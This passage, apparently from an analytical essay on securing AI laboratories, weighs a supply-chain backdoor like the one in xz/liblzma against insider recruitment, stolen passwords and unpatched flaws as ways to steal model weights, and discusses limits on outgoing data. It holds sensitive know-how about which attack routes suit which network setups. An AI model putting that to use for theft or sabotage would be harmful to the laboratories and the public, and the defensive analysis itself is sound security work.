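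RAND's successor report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), studies how to protect a different target, the techniques that make AI systems better or cheaper. It lists 44 ways to steal these techniques, again including attacks through operating systems, and correctly describes XZ Utils as a compression library compromised in a coordinated effort. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* repeats much of the 2024 list, including deliberate compromise of the machine learning supply chain.

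Thiergart and colleagues have tried to turn RAND's fifth level into detailed requirements. Their March 2026 draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It includes supply-chain compromise among the threats, but most of its guidance on it concerns chips, suppliers and training data. For instance, it quotes an American government rule about checking products for backdoors before accepting them, and the specific instructions that follow are about testing a sample of AI accelerators.

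A general rule in the draft should cover liblzma. Machines with direct access to the weights would sit in isolated "weight enclaves" and run as little software as possible, all of it tested and signed. Thiergart and colleagues quote a government text that mentions shared libraries as one level at which an organisation can approve software. But they don't seem to give specific guidance on base Linux packages or explain how thoroughly to test code from a distribution. This may be because the first version covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chip designs.

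Of these documents, the SL5 draft comes closest to a view from inside the laboratories. Its acknowledgements include Anthropic's deputy head of security and OpenAI's head of security, with a note that being listed does not imply endorsement. In 2024 RAND wrote that AI companies' voluntary safety frameworks called for stronger security as models became riskier, but did not yet contain concrete plans for it. The SL5 draft sets out such plans in some detail, but as a target for 2028 or 2029, so it is not evidence of what any laboratory does today.

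### The case for worrying about base libraries

A laboratory installs its base libraries itself on nearly every machine, and some of them run as root from startup. Most defences are designed to detect outsiders trying to get in, but a signed Ubuntu package is part of the approved system. The firewall allows it, the malware scanner doesn't flag it, and the gold image includes it.

The more serious problem is that the same library can be on both sides of every barrier. RAND asks for independent layers of security, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. It calls for two at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5. If the login, storage and monitoring servers all run the same infected sshd, and each can reach the next, an attacker with the backdoor's key can get into all three, and the laboratory has only one independent layer where it thought it had three.

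Thiergart and colleagues accept this argument for encryption devices. They require two from different suppliers, one after the other, on every link between sites, so that a flaw in one product can't expose the traffic. They set no similar rule for the operating systems of the machines behind those devices.

A backdoor in a base library also suits an attacker who doesn't yet know what he will want. The xz backdoor could have stayed usable in Ubuntu 24.04 until 2029, and in that time the attacker could have chosen whichever laboratory had the most valuable model. The operation probably cost at most a little over $1 million, about a thousandth of what Thiergart and colleagues expect a leading state to spend. The same key would also have worked at every other organisation with a suitable server, so the cost per target could have been very small.

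The attacker could also have moved on from xz to the Linux kernel. Jia Tan was about to become a named maintainer of the kernel's separate xz code, and Cox points out in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* that the ability to send kernel patches would have been useful for future work. A kernel backdoor could have avoided several of the conditions that limited the one in liblzma, because the kernel also runs on Arm machines and is shared by every container on a machine.

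### The case that other routes are cheaper

Backdooring xz would have been a poor way to steal the weights of one particular model. Jia Tan's operator spent 28 months getting into position, and then had no control over which organisations would install the backdoor. A laboratory could have escaped by keeping Ubuntu 22.04 for another year or by putting its servers behind a VPN, without knowing it was in danger. By the time the backdoor was ready, the model the attacker originally wanted would have been out of date.

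Every use would also have risked exposing the backdoor, so a state with such a key might well have saved it for military or government networks. At a laboratory with good internal barriers, an attacker who took that risk would have gained root access to a machine, but would still have had to find the weights, gain access to them and get them out.

An employee with legitimate access is already past some of those barriers. RAND's experts differed widely on how feasible supply-chain attacks were, but they generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk. Recruiting an insider can also be safer than it sounds because, as RAND explains, a foreign agency can hide its identity and approach an employee in the name of a cause the employee already supports, such as openness in AI research.

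Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found even stronger concern among the people they consulted, who rated threats from human intelligence, such as bribery and deception, as highly feasible for attackers at every level of skill. This finding is less conclusive for weights because they were asking about research ideas, which an employee can give away in conversation. A terabyte of weights is too much to memorize, so a recruited employee would also have to get past the limits on copying and outgoing data.

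Stolen passwords and old software flaws take few resources to exploit and are easy to use against a chosen target. A stolen login works equally well on Arm machines and on Ubuntu 22.04. RAND gives the example of the password company LastPass, where a serious breach began with a flaw in media software on an employee's own computer. The fix had been available for more than two years. An attacker who can get in that way doesn't need to spend years helping to maintain a compression library.

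### Where the two views part

Much of the disagreement is about how a particular laboratory has arranged its network. Its engineers could settle that part by checking which machines accept SSH connections, from where, and whether the machines that hold model weights need sshd. If these machines don't run it, or accept connections only from a few computers with different base software, a backdoor like Jia Tan's would give an attacker very little. If one infected login server can reach everything, the argument about shared libraries is much stronger.

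RAND's experts had a heated debate about limits on outgoing data. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought they would fail to stop theft and would seriously hamper legitimate work. The scale of a public AI service may explain part of the disagreement. A service that produces a million tokens (fragments of words) a second, at about four bytes each, sends out a terabyte of ordinary answers in roughly three days, so a limit that would stop the theft of a one-terabyte model would also shut down the service.

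A laboratory can partly get around this by using a device that lets out only finished answers, after checking that they are text and belong to real requests. It can restrict research and training systems much more tightly, because they don't serve the public. Thiergart and colleagues design their enclaves for development, training and internal use, and suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves. They acknowledge that the approach works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to cross the boundary.

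The two sides may also be thinking of different goals. A cap of 400 kilobytes an hour would make stealing a large model hopeless, but an attacker could still send out almost 10 megabytes a day, enough for a great deal of source code and many research notes. An attacker who wanted to sabotage a training run would not need to send out any data. Root access to the right machine is therefore very useful for both purposes, even if copying the weights would take too long.

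At most laboratories, an attacker who wanted only to steal weights seems more likely to use an easier method. Stolen passwords could get the attacker into a poorly protected laboratory, and an infected sshd would be of little use against one with isolated machines and a physical limit on outgoing data. The backdoor would be most useful against a laboratory between these two, which had trained its staff, fixed its known flaws and protected its passwords, but still let its servers connect freely to one another and send out unlimited data.
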